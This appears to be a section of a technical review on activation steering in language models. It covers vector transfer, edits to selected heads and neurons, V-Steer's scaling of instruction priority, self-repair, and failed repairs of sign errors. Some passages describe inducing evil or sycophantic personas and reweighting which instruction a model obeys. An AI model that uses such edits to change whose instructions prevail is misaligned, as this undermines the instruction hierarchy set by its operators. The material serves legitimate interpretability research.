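A direction and layer that work in one model are weak evidence of what will work in another. Liu cites a 2025 paper by Da Silva and colleagues, which found that steering success varied widely across 36 models from 14 families, and another by Braun and colleagues, which found concepts that could not be steered at any layer. The layer where the probe best separated overthinking from correct answers also differed between models. It was layer 17 of 32 in Llama but layer 5 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and steering failed in both.

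Chen and colleagues used one recipe across models and tasks, so their results can be compared. The table gives the reduction in tool calls relative to the unsteered model. Each task had a vector for its own tool: running code for maths, searching the web for current facts, and asking the user about vague requests.

| Model | Maths | Current facts | Vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 33% | 38% |
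| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 27% | 65% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 78% | −1% | 9% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 92% | 14% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 9% | 9% |

On questions about current facts, steering had no useful effect in Mistral-Nemo and little in Llama-3.1-70B, probably because these questions can't be answered without a search, so the rest of the prompt still leads the model to use the tool. A paper that tested only maths could have reported that the method works everywhere.

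Small changes in format also affect how well a vector works. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector computed from responses that used headings removed 92.9% of tool calls when the model used the same headings, but 63.9% when it wrote its actions as JSON. A vector computed from JSON responses removed only 15.5% of tool calls when the model used headings. Renaming the "Code" heading "Compute" hardly weakened the first vector's effect, but renaming it "Execute" lowered the share of calls removed to 55.5%. The vector evidently captures something broader than one word but narrower than a general tendency to use tools.

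Transferring a vector from one model to another is harder still, because their activations have different coordinates and often different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of their three models on neutral text. If $M$ maps activations of model A to those of model B, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$. A probe from A has to score B's activations, so it is transferred with the transpose of the map from B back to A. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the text about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral text. The 12 combinations involve only three models, so an oddity in Gemma, whose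 own mean difference is a poor probe, affects eight of them.

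## Editing selected heads or neurons instead of the whole residual stream

After finding a good direction and layer, a researcher has to decide how much of that layer to edit. Most steering adds a vector to the whole residual stream, but it is also possible to change the output of only a few attention heads, or a few of the numbers in those outputs. People expect a narrow edit to do less damage because the stream also carries facts, grammar and instructions unrelated to the target behaviour.

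### What an edit to one head reaches

An edit to the stream at layer 14 reaches every component that reads the stream from there on, which means all the later heads and MLPs and finally the unembedding matrix. Adding a vector to the output of a single head in layer 14 reaches those same components. If head $i$ writes its output $o_i$ to the stream through a matrix $W_i$, then

$$(o_i + \delta)\,W_i = o_i W_i + \delta W_i$$

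The edit is therefore identical to adding $\delta W_i$ to the stream just after the attention block. The only difference from editing the whole stream is that fewer directions are available. A head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128 numbers, so edits to three heads can change the 4,096-dimensional stream only within a subspace of at most 384 dimensions.

If the head edit does less harm, the reason must lie in the vector. The stream is a sum, so the difference in means between two groups of prompts is also a sum, with one term $v_c$ for each component $c$ that has written to the stream so far:

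$$v_{\text{stream}} = \sum_c v_c$$

Suppose the behaviour depends on a direction $p$, while a perpendicular direction $q$ encodes something irrelevant, such as wording that one group of prompts happens to share. The full difference is $4p + 3q$, and the heads that produce the behaviour account for $3p + 0.5q$ of it. Moving the stream by 8 along $p$ requires doubling the full vector, which adds 6 along $q$. Scaling the heads' vector by 8/3 produces the same movement along $p$ but adds only about 1.3 along $q$. The heads' vector would be worse, however, if the heads had written $3p + 5q$ and other components had cancelled part of the $5q$.

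The two kinds of edit differ for other operations. Doubling one head's output doubles only that head's contribution, whereas doubling the residual stream doubles everything in it.

### Adding a vector to a few heads

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the heads that give a model's responses a persona. They studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (expecting to fail). For each persona, they compared responses under system prompts that asked for it with responses under neutral prompts, and computed the difference in mean activations before and after every attention block and MLP.

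In the residual stream, the direction of this difference turned sharply after one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. To find the heads within that block, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the block's total difference:

$$s_i = v_i \cdot v_{\text{attn}}, \qquad v_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i v_i$$

The scores of all heads add up to the squared length of $v_{\text{attn}}$, so each score is that head's share of the total. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call these three "style modulation heads." The method uses only averages and dot products, so it doesn't need patching.

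Two causal tests support the choice. In the first, adding the difference vector to the output of one block at a time raised the trait substantially only at the attention blocks already identified (or, for hallucination in Qwen, at layer 19). But each block received its own raw difference times 2.5, so blocks with a larger difference were steered more strongly. In the second, setting high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero sharply lowered the trait score under a system prompt that specified the persona, while removing random heads did not. This ablation began with heads in layer 20 and then included heads in layers 15 and 19, so the full drop isn't evidence that three heads alone produce a persona.

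They then compared places to steer. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For every coherence level from 80 upward, they took the strongest trait expression that any steering strength produced without coherence falling below that level, and averaged the results. Across six personas and two tasks (inducing a persona under a neutral prompt, and suppressing one that the prompt asked for), steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

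Some of the gaps were large. For inducing humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the stream after the attention block and 17.8 for the stream after the MLP. Steering the attention block's whole output scored 28.9. That edit and the three-head edit enter the stream at the same point, so the gain must come from leaving out the other heads' contributions. Adding heads whose output opposed the persona, which Izawa and colleagues had guessed might help keep the text coherent, lowered the score to 41.1.

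The three exceptions in Llama all involved inducing a harmful persona. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after the attention block scored 56.3, while steering the three heads scored 38.5. The researchers suggest that harmful responses depend on more than style. The heads were also less concentrated in larger models, appearing in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B.

### Scaling what a component already writes

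Adding a vector can make a head write something it never wrote before. A more conservative edit only strengthens, weakens or reverses what is already there. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, give each component one number at each token position:

$$h' = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha)$$

Training sets the numbers $\alpha$, while $\beta$ controls the strength and sign of the whole edit. The training objective rewards flipping the model's choice between two answers. It penalises changing the probabilities of other tokens and using many non-zero numbers. In GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and a prompt of 19 tokens, scaling one output per layer at each token takes 912 numbers, whereas steering vectors at the same places take about 1.46 million.

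Under this formula, scaling can change only the size and sign of a head's output. If a head writes $(2, 0)$, scaling can produce $(6, 0)$ or $(-2, 0)$ but never $(0, 1)$. If it writes nothing on a given prompt, scaling has no effect. Scaling a head that writes a refusal signal only on harmful requests therefore can't make the model refuse a harmless one, however large $\alpha$ is.

Stoehr and colleagues tested only small models and two artificial tasks. Over a range of training settings, scaling and steering vectors offered similar trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone. But in a direct comparison on country capitals, scaling was less effective. It scored −1.57 on new prompts, while steering vectors scored −0.12, where 0 means the edit always flips the answer. Computing the scaling factors from the current activations for each prompt improved scaling's score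 to −0.30.

#### V-Steer

Scaling suits conflicts between instructions, where the wanted instruction is already in the prompt but has too little influence. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, which uses scaling to make models favour the system prompt over a conflicting request from the user. An attention head turns each earlier token into a value vector, and its output is the average of these vectors weighted by attention. Models cache the prompt's value vectors so that they don't have to recompute them for every new word. V-Steer edits this cache once, before the model begins its response. At selected heads, it multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25.

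V-Steer scales a head's values instead of its attention weights, which avoids reducing the weight on the rest of the prompt. Suppose a head puts weight 0.3 on the system instruction, 0.4 on the user's instruction and 0.3 on everything else. Scaling the values gives effective weights of 1.05, 0.1 and 0.3, so the rest of the prompt counts as much as before. Scaling the attention weights by the same factors gives 0.72, 0.07 and 0.21, because they have to add up to one. The rest of the prompt, which may contain the task, then loses almost a third of its weight. However, value scaling makes the head write a longer vector than normal, since its effective weights add up to 1.45.

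V-Steer chooses its heads anew for each prompt. It takes the token $y$ that the unedited model is about to write first and asks how much each instruction contributes to that token's logit through each head. For a head with attention weights $a_j$, value vectors $v_j$ and output matrix $W_i$, the contribution of an instruction $A$ is

$$\phi_A = \sum_{j \in A} a_j\,(v_j W_i) \cdot u_y$$

where $u_y$ is the token's unembedding vector. If the system prompt demands English, the user demands French and the model is about to begin with "Je", V-Steer edits the heads through which the French demand adds more to "Je" than the English one does. This measure, direct logit attribution, ignores anything that later layers do with a head's output. In models where several heads share one set of values, flagging one head also edits its neighbours.

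On a benchmark of such conflicts, three models followed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases without steering and in 70% to 92% with V-Steer. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt never raised the share above 32%. V-Steer can also favor the demand of the person with less authority. When a user message attributed one demand to a CEO and a conflicting one to an intern, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's demand 42.1% of the time, and strengthening the intern's demand with V-Steer cut this to 14.9%. A fixed vector like the one Balp-Straffon and colleagues used can pick up a preference for plain text or a particular tense. V-Steer is less prone to this because it scales whatever the chosen instruction contains.

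The most useful comparison is between different choices of heads. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over four versions of the benchmark. A response counts as collapsed if it repeats any five-token phrase more than twice.

| Heads edited | Followed system prompt | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not reported |
| Selected by V-Steer | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
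| Only those V-Steer leaves out | 9.8% | 0.38% |
| Selected by gradient | 82.4% | 0.02% |

In Zeng and colleagues' figures, editing all heads did better than editing their selected heads in all four versions, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and selecting heads by gradient, which takes later layers into account, did better in three. These results are slightly less favourable than their claim that their selection matches or beats every alternative. The main argument for selection is that responses collapsed 14 times as often when all heads were edited, though this amounts to about one extra collapsed response in 370.

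Editing a random half of the heads caused more collapses than editing every head, so the number of edited heads doesn't explain the collapses. The heads that V-Steer leaves out contribute almost nothing to obedience, and editing them caused the highest collapse rate. In these heads, the system instruction already has at least about as much influence as the user's, so multiplying it by 3.5 may push the heads far outside their normal range for no benefit.

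### Selecting single neurons

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) edit individual neurons rather than whole heads. They define a neuron as a single number in an attention head's output at the last token of the prompt. Qwen3 8B has about 147,000 of them. They aim to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital, when the prompt gives neither instructions nor examples.

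Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI) starts with a form of attribution patching. It measures how each neuron's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none, then estimates how much adding that difference would raise the right answer's logit. It keeps the $n$ neurons with the highest estimates. Then, for up to 50 steps, it revises which neurons to edit and how strongly, each time recomputing the effects with the current edits in place.

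The revision matters because neurons interact. Suppose editing either of two neurons raises the logit by 3, but both act through the same later component, which can't respond any further after one edit. Editing both still raises the logit by only 3, so editing a different second neuron would help more. Ernst and colleagues found such interactions on the French task, where even some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates lowered the logit of the right answer.

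The experiments covered 12 tasks on three models. The answer appears in the prompt in "extractive" tasks but not in "abstractive" ones. The table compares the accuracy of DSI and function vectors, an earlier method that averages the outputs of important heads and adds the result to the residual stream as one dense vector. Function vectors could not be applied to Gemma because of its extra normalisation layer.

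| Edit | Abstractive: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Extractive: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.03, 0.12 |
| Function vector at its best layer | 0.57, 0.33, – | 0.63, 0.43, – |
| 64 neurons without revision | 0.66, 0.53, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.65, 0.74 |
| 64 neurons with revision | 0.89, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 |

Sixty-four neurons are fewer than 0.1% of each model's total, and on many tasks between 4 and 32 were enough. DSI often matched the accuracy the model reached with ten examples in the prompt. Editing several thousand neurons instead of 64 raised average accuracy by at most three points.

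The comparison with function vectors tests more than sparsity, because only DSI trains on the right answers. On AxBench, a benchmark for bringing a given concept into open-ended text, DSI was only about as good as trained dense methods, and editing fewer neurons generally lowered its score. The 12 tasks are also easy to score, since the researchers checked only the first token of each answer. Sparse edits can clearly work, but much of DSI's lead over function vectors probably comes from training.

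### Editing several layers at once

Later layers can counteract a small edit made at one layer, so *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) edits the residual stream at four or five layers spread over the model. It links a sparse-autoencoder feature at one edited layer to a feature at the next if both are active on the same input and their directions have a cosine above 0.1. It then keeps the 30 links that best distinguish prompts with the target behaviour from prompts without it. At each edited layer, it averages the directions of the linked features and adds the result to the stream, using the same strength at every layer.

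Even a cosine of 0.1 is well above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions. The requirement is meant to stop the edits from working against each other.

Suppose that every six layers undo half of a push. A push of 4 at layer 6 then shrinks to 0.5 by layer 24. Pushes of 1 at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 add up to the same total, but they leave $0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.875$. A single push of 4 at layer 24 would leave all 4, so compensation alone favors editing late. Editing at several layers makes sense if components between them also have to receive the signal. Saadatinia and colleagues argue that later layers compensate, but they did not measure this compensation.

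CircuitSteer was compared with eight other methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much four of the nine methods reduced the target behaviour. Two of these add differences in means, one at a single layer and the other at several. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an older method, adds vectors to 20 attention heads. A dash means that no steering strength reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 while keeping perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, within the permitted range.

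| Model and behaviour | One layer | Several layers | ITI | CircuitSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (web prompts) | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Gemma, toxicity (comments) | – | – | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Gemma, anger | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.230 | 0.135 |
| Gemma, sycophancy | – | – | – | 0.057 |
| Llama, toxicity (web prompts) | 0.090 | 0.114 | – | 0.128 |
| Llama, toxicity (comments) | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
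| Llama, anger | 0.023 | 0.038 | – | 0.091 |
| Llama, sycophancy | – | – | 0.356 | 0.156 |

CircuitSteer was the only method with a usable setting in all eight cases, but ITI, which edits selected heads, had a larger effect in four of the five cases where it worked. The table therefore supports CircuitSteer as the more dependable method but gives no general reason to prefer broad edits.

The evidence that several layers are necessary is mixed. In Llama, restricting CircuitSteer to one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method at the same strength, and kept perplexity closer to normal. On toxicity in Llama, the two versions tied. Sycophancy in Gemma was the only case where the full method worked and every reduced version failed. On toxicity in Gemma, dropping the alignment requirement improved the result from 0.075 to 0.088. The permitted perplexity range also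 extends down to a hundredth of the normal value, though very low perplexity can be a sign of repetition.

Using more layers isn't enough by itself. When Saadatinia and colleagues added ordinary difference-in-means vectors at the same layers as CircuitSteer, the behaviour did not decrease further and perplexity rose sharply. CircuitSteer edits the whole stream at many layers, but only along directions built from a few dozen features.

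### When a narrow edit is too narrow

An edit is too narrow if the components it leaves alone can still produce the behaviour, or if the edited part would need an extreme push to outweigh them. Pushing that hard can cancel the expected benefit of a narrow edit. This may have happened in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments, where strong pushes on a few heads lowered exam scores more than a weak push on every head.

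The right size for an edit can also depend on how it is spread across layers. With fewer than 64 neurons, DSI worked much better when the neurons came from all layers than when they came from only one. With 64 or more, a single layer was enough.

An edit to a narrow set of heads can still do damage if it covers too much of the prompt. V-Steer normally edits only the 5 to 20 tokens that state each constraint. A simpler version scales the entire system message and the entire user message, which also weakens the task. This version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU exam from 66.1% to 57.6%. Scaling the user message down by a quarter instead of three quarters brought the score back to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system prompt in 60.6% of conflicts.

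None of this supports a fixed rule such as "three heads" or "64 neurons". A fair way to choose is to try several numbers of heads or neurons, tune the strength separately for each, and compare the damage at the same level of success. Izawa and colleagues' coherence-based score comes close to this. V-Steer's comparison of head selections used the same pair of scaling factors throughout, so a weaker edit to all heads might have caused no more collapses than editing only selected heads.

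### Control and responsibility

A tiny edit that changes a behaviour does not show that the edited part is responsible for it. Geiger and colleagues argue that one can control a model without understanding it. In the linear approximation behind attribution patching, an edit of length $c/\lVert g \rVert$ along a component's gradient $g$ raises the output by $c$. A small edit to any component with a sizeable gradient will therefore change the output, even if the component's activation is the same with and without the behaviour.

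Stoehr and colleagues note that an effective edit doesn't establish where a behaviour is located, because edits elsewhere may work just as well. In their own experiments, five training runs on the same prompt produced steering vectors with different directions, although the places where the vectors changed the size of the activations most were more consistent.

When DSI could select neurons from any layer, it picked 64 mostly from middle and later layers, but 64 neurons from a single layer a third of the way through the model worked about as well. At most one of these sets can be the single place where the model represents the task, and possibly neither is. On AxBench, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the successful 256-neuron edits, for concepts as different as grammatical patterns and personal struggles. Editing those neurons is a good way to influence text in general, so finding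 them in the edit for one concept reveals little about that concept.

A stronger case that a component is responsible for a behavior needs evidence that the unedited model uses it. Izawa and colleagues found such evidence when they removed high-scoring heads and persona scores dropped. V-Steer's comparison with unselected heads is weaker evidence because it shows only that the same edit fails on those heads, and a different edit might work. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their selected heads form a stable circuit for deciding whose instructions to follow.

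## Why a correctly located edit can still fail

Suppose a model favours the wrong word by 3 logits, with one layer contributing +4 and the rest of the network −1. Removing that layer's contribution leaves −1, so the model writes the other word. Now suppose six layers contribute +1 each, for a lead of 6. An analysis can correctly find all six, but removing two of them still leaves a lead of 4. If each of the other four then contributes 1.25 instead of 1, the lead falls only to 5.

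An edit in the right place can fail because the margin it must overcome is too large, because too many components contribute to that margin, or because the rest of the network reacts to the edit.

### Self-repair and opposition

Self-repair is the reaction in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which made the name movers look unimportant, are an example. McGrath and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the problem with a toy model. A component $x$ normally copies an input signal $u$, and later components add something that may depend on both:

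$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Two choices of $f$ leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero. The first is $f = -x$, which the paper calls erasure. The second is self-repair, where $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. If $u = 3$, erasure gives $y = 0$ before and after the ablation, and self-repair gives $y = 3$ before and after. Ablation has no effect in either case, even though $x$ normally supplies all of the output under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

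Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair is widespread but imperfect and noisy. One cause is the rescaling of the residual stream. If an ablation reduces the stream's norm from 5 to 4, rescaling multiplies everything left in it by 5/4, so a remaining lead of 2 becomes 2.5. Another cause is a small number of neurons in late MLPs that normally counteract an attention head's output and do so less when the head is ablated.

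*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition of this second kind, already present in the intact model. Suppose a head contributes +4 and a later component always cancels half of that, leaving a lead of 2. Ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 4. Half the loss appears to have been repaired, although no component has taken over the head's function.

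A backup that becomes active only when the usual component fails shouldn't reduce the effect of a steering vector that strengthens the behaviour, but a counterweight should cancel half of whatever the vector adds.

Both kinds of repair can occur together. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier tokens, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that suppress copying relaxed until they suppressed almost nothing, so further relaxation could not have offset the loss of many more heads. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the backup heads' inputs, the backup heads did not react in the same way. They must have been responding to something else that the full ablation changed, perhaps through components in between.

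A dormant backup is hard to find in the intact model because ablating it there changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore ablates the known components first, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. If ablating a head normally leaves the output unchanged but lowers it by 2 once the name movers are gone, the head's score is 2. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the paper reports results for eight other models.

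Some behaviours have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to process whether something is alive, then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The best replacements had close to zero faithfulness. This search used the same method and data as the one that found the original circuits, so it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

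### Layers that undo each other's work

Opposition between layers is also common in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers wrote to the stream for about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both layers write vectors of length 10, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels 2 of the 10 units the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network.

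The researchers rescaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input to test whether the second layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the second layer's opposition and shrinking it weakened the opposition, in a roughly linear relationship. When they removed the contribution, the second layer often wrote in the missing direction. This effect resembles self-repair and was strongest in early layers.

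The second layer cancelled some changes and amplified others. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how it responds to small changes along the directions in which the first layer wrote most. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels a change completely, and +0.5, which enlarges it by half. They suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, but did not test this. They also suggest that steering often needs very strong pushes because it has to exceed the next layer's correction. In their experiment, the correction began to weaken once they had more than doubled the first layer's contribution.

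*Stories in Space* (2026) may show such a correction during steering. Adding a probe's weights at one layer did not change the model's behaviour, but steering a range of layers did. After the single-layer edit, probes at the next few layers detected the added vector, but probes at later layers did not. The paper attributes this loss to self-repair, though the vector's effect may instead have stayed in the residual stream along a direction that the later probes don't read. The layer may also have been a poor choice, since the researchers picked it by probe accuracy.

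Models can also counteract an edit while generating a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to steer models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with words like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. Setting 26 features to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so those features account for at most part of the recovery. Such recovery is rare enough to be a minor obstacle to steering, but a test that scores only the first few words of a response would miss it.

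### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, by Agarwal and colleagues, tests whether knowing where a model writes a wrong sign is enough to change the sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B had to compute a determinant whose value is 83. It calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term. That turned −120 into +120, so the model answered 323.

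The researchers collected such errors from Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B on two tasks, 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts. Including correct solutions for comparison, they had 3,253 cases. They used a first batch of 1,000 to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept the other 2,253 for the tests. In each case they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign, so the text before the edit was exactly what the model had written.

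The logit lens shows how far the written sign leads the opposite sign, in logits, at each layer. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. Correct signs usually appeared just as late, apart from Gemma's on determinants, so the location did not distinguish an error from a correct answer.

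The researchers recorded predictions for each model before they tested the second batch. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. They correctly predicted that steering would fail for Phi. Because the predictions could draw on the first batch, their success is good evidence that the results replicate, but not that they could be predicted from the location alone. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which layers were fixed in advance for Gemma. One names layers 58 and 60, while the other names 55 and 58 and says the second batch later favoured 58 and 60. Gemma's steering results may therefore not be a fully independent test.

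#### Stamps, amplifiers and rescue layers

Direct logit attribution showed that a few late MLP layers did much of the writing in most of the models, but in different ways. A "stamp" pushes toward minus regardless of which sign the model is writing. An "amplifier" pushes toward whichever sign the model is already writing. Both push toward minus when the model writes minus, so they can be distinguished only when it writes plus.

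On determinants, Llama's layer 79 added an average of 2.99 logits to the lead of a wrong plus and 3.38 to that of a correct one, which makes it an amplifier. Qwen's layer 75 subtracted 0.72 logits from the lead of a wrong plus and 1.02 from that of a correct one, which makes it a stamp. Qwen still writes plus because layer 77, a rescue layer, pushes hardest toward plus in those cases. Phi has one layer of each kind, and Mistral's layers had no clear role. Gemma's layer 58 acted as a stamp on wrong determinants and as an amplifier on correct ones, so a layer's role can depend on the cases.

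All the stamps favoured minus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn this bias from mathematical writing, where negative results have a minus sign but positive ones usually have no sign. They did not measure this pattern in any training text, but Qwen's stamp at layer 78 was present before the model's instruction training.

#### Ablating the layers

Ablating a single attention head had little effect in most of the models. Outside Gemma, the largest change in the lead was 0.46 logits, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. On integrals in Gemma, ablating one head lowered the lead by 1.01 logits in the first batch and ablating another raised it by 1.36, but both effects shrank by more than half in the second. Outside Llama, ablating a single MLP layer never lowered the lead by more than 0.63 logits in the second batch. Ablating five layers together had a much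 larger effect in some models, lowering the lead by 2.52 logits on determinants in Qwen, and by 4.25 on determinants and 7.09 on integrals in Llama.

The results would be nearly the same if several layers each contributed a share and none reacted to the loss of the others, so this pattern doesn't establish the self-repair that the researchers see in it. In Llama, the two strongest layers had separate effects of 3.46 and 2.62 on integrals, which add up to 6.08 of the 7.09. In Qwen, the separate effects of five layers on determinants could add up to at most 2.14, slightly less than the joint effect.

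The kind of ablation also matters. The paper describes it both as removing the part of a layer's output along the sign direction and as replacing the output with its average. The second description fits the data better, because directly subtracting the sign direction at Llama's layer 79 lowered the lead on determinants by 0.86, while the ablation lowered it by 1.79. Replacing an output with its average is a poor test for stamps. If a layer adds 2 logits toward minus in every case, its average is also 2, so the replacement changes nothing.

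#### Subtracting the sign direction

For steering, the researchers took the unembedding vector of the minus token, subtracted that of the plus token, adjusted the result for the final rescaling and gave it length one. They then edited the output $o$ of two late layers along this direction $d$:

$$o' = o - \alpha\,(o \cdot d)\,d$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes everything the layer wrote along $d$. At $\alpha = 3$, it reverses that contribution and doubles it, so a layer that wrote 2 toward minus now writes 4 toward plus, and a layer that wrote 2 toward plus now writes 4 toward minus.

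The table shows the results at $\alpha = 3$. The flipped signs are minus signs in wrong solutions from the second batch. The last two columns show the correct signs that the same edit reversed, with both batches combined.

| Model and task | Errors peaking late | Minus flipped in errors | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
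| Mistral, determinants | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi, determinants | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| Llama, determinants | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen, determinants | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma, integrals | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | 64 of 175 | 0 of 25 |
| Mistral, integrals | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
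| Phi, integrals | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
| Llama, integrals | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen, integrals | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 | – |

The share of flipped signs ranged from 4% to 93%, although the errors peaked late in every row. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weight edits in 2023. Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 minus signs across both batches, so general disturbance did not cause the flips.

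That control is a weaker test than it seems. The sign direction comes from the output vectors of the two signs, so a push along it directly changes one sign's lead over the other, while a push along a random direction barely changes it. The researchers also applied the formula to middle layers, where it had almost no effect. The formula subtracts a multiple of what a layer itself writes along $d$, and the middle layers write very little there, so the push was small. An equally large push in those layers might also have worked.

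#### An edit against minus signs

The table's results for correct solutions show that the edit removed minus signs whether or not they were mistakes. On Llama's determinants, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. Wrong solutions can also contain correct signs, and nine of the 42 flips in Llama's wrong determinants reversed a minus sign that had been right. A developer who looked only at the errors would have seen a useful repair, but applying the edit to every solution would have ruined most of the correct minus signs.

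In Llama and Mistral, the edit affected plus signs as well as minus signs. In Llama, it turned 29 of 68 plus signs in wrong determinants into minus signs, which is what the formula should do to an amplifier. The correct plus signs may have stayed correct because they had larger leads. In Mistral, the edit broke most correct signs of both kinds.

Copying activations from correct solutions did not repair the errors either. When the researchers replaced the output of Llama's layer 79 in wrong determinants with its average from correct solutions, 27 of 189 signs flipped. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign, 8 flipped. Most of the first result therefore came from mixing plus and minus signs in the average, not from any difference between correct and wrong solutions.

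They also tried the reverse and concluded that an error signal can break a correct answer, but the evidence for this is weak. Copying the average output from wrong solutions into correct ones lowered Llama's lead by up to 3.09 logits on determinants but broke none of 130 answers. In Qwen, it broke 1 of 123 correct minus signs. The paper also cites many broken answers from Mistral, but those came from subtracting the sign direction, not from copying the average output.

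All these results concern only the sign token. After a strong edit, the model often continued its solution without reaching a readable final answer, so the study couldn't measure how many problems the edit would have solved.

### Why Phi resisted

The edit reduced Phi's lead substantially, but the signs stayed the same because the lead was so large to begin with. On wrong minus signs in determinants, the edit lowered Phi's lead by 8.80 logits on average, more than in any other model. On integrals it lowered the lead by 14.91, second only to Llama. In the first batch, Phi's median lead was 17.8 logits on determinants, and most integrals had leads of 28 to 32. The median was between 5.5 and 7.5 in most of the other models, and between 0.5 and 3 in Mistral.

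The choice of operation made the problem worse. Phi's layers wrote more along the sign direction when the lead was larger, so subtracting a multiple of their output cut the lead by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. On determinants, about 58% of the lead remained after the edit, so a lead of 17.8 would fall to about 10.3. The only two first-batch cases that flipped at this strength started with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75. Adding a vector of fixed length would not scale with the lead in this way, but the study did not include this edit.

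Stronger edits did flip some of Phi's signs. At $\alpha = 12$, editing layer 37 flipped 12 of 57 wrong determinants, and editing layer 39 flipped 29 of 40 wrong integrals. Calculating a separate strength for each case from its response to weaker edits, and editing both layers, flipped 5 of 10 determinants and 2 of 6 integrals. The direction can therefore change the sign in Phi, but only at strengths many times higher than those that worked elsewhere.

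In Phi, more layers also contribute to the error. On determinants, fifteen MLP layers contributed to the wrong sign, and the two edited layers supplied only 19% of the total. Ablating all fifteen lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. On integrals, the same kind of ablation raised the lead by 2.23 logits.

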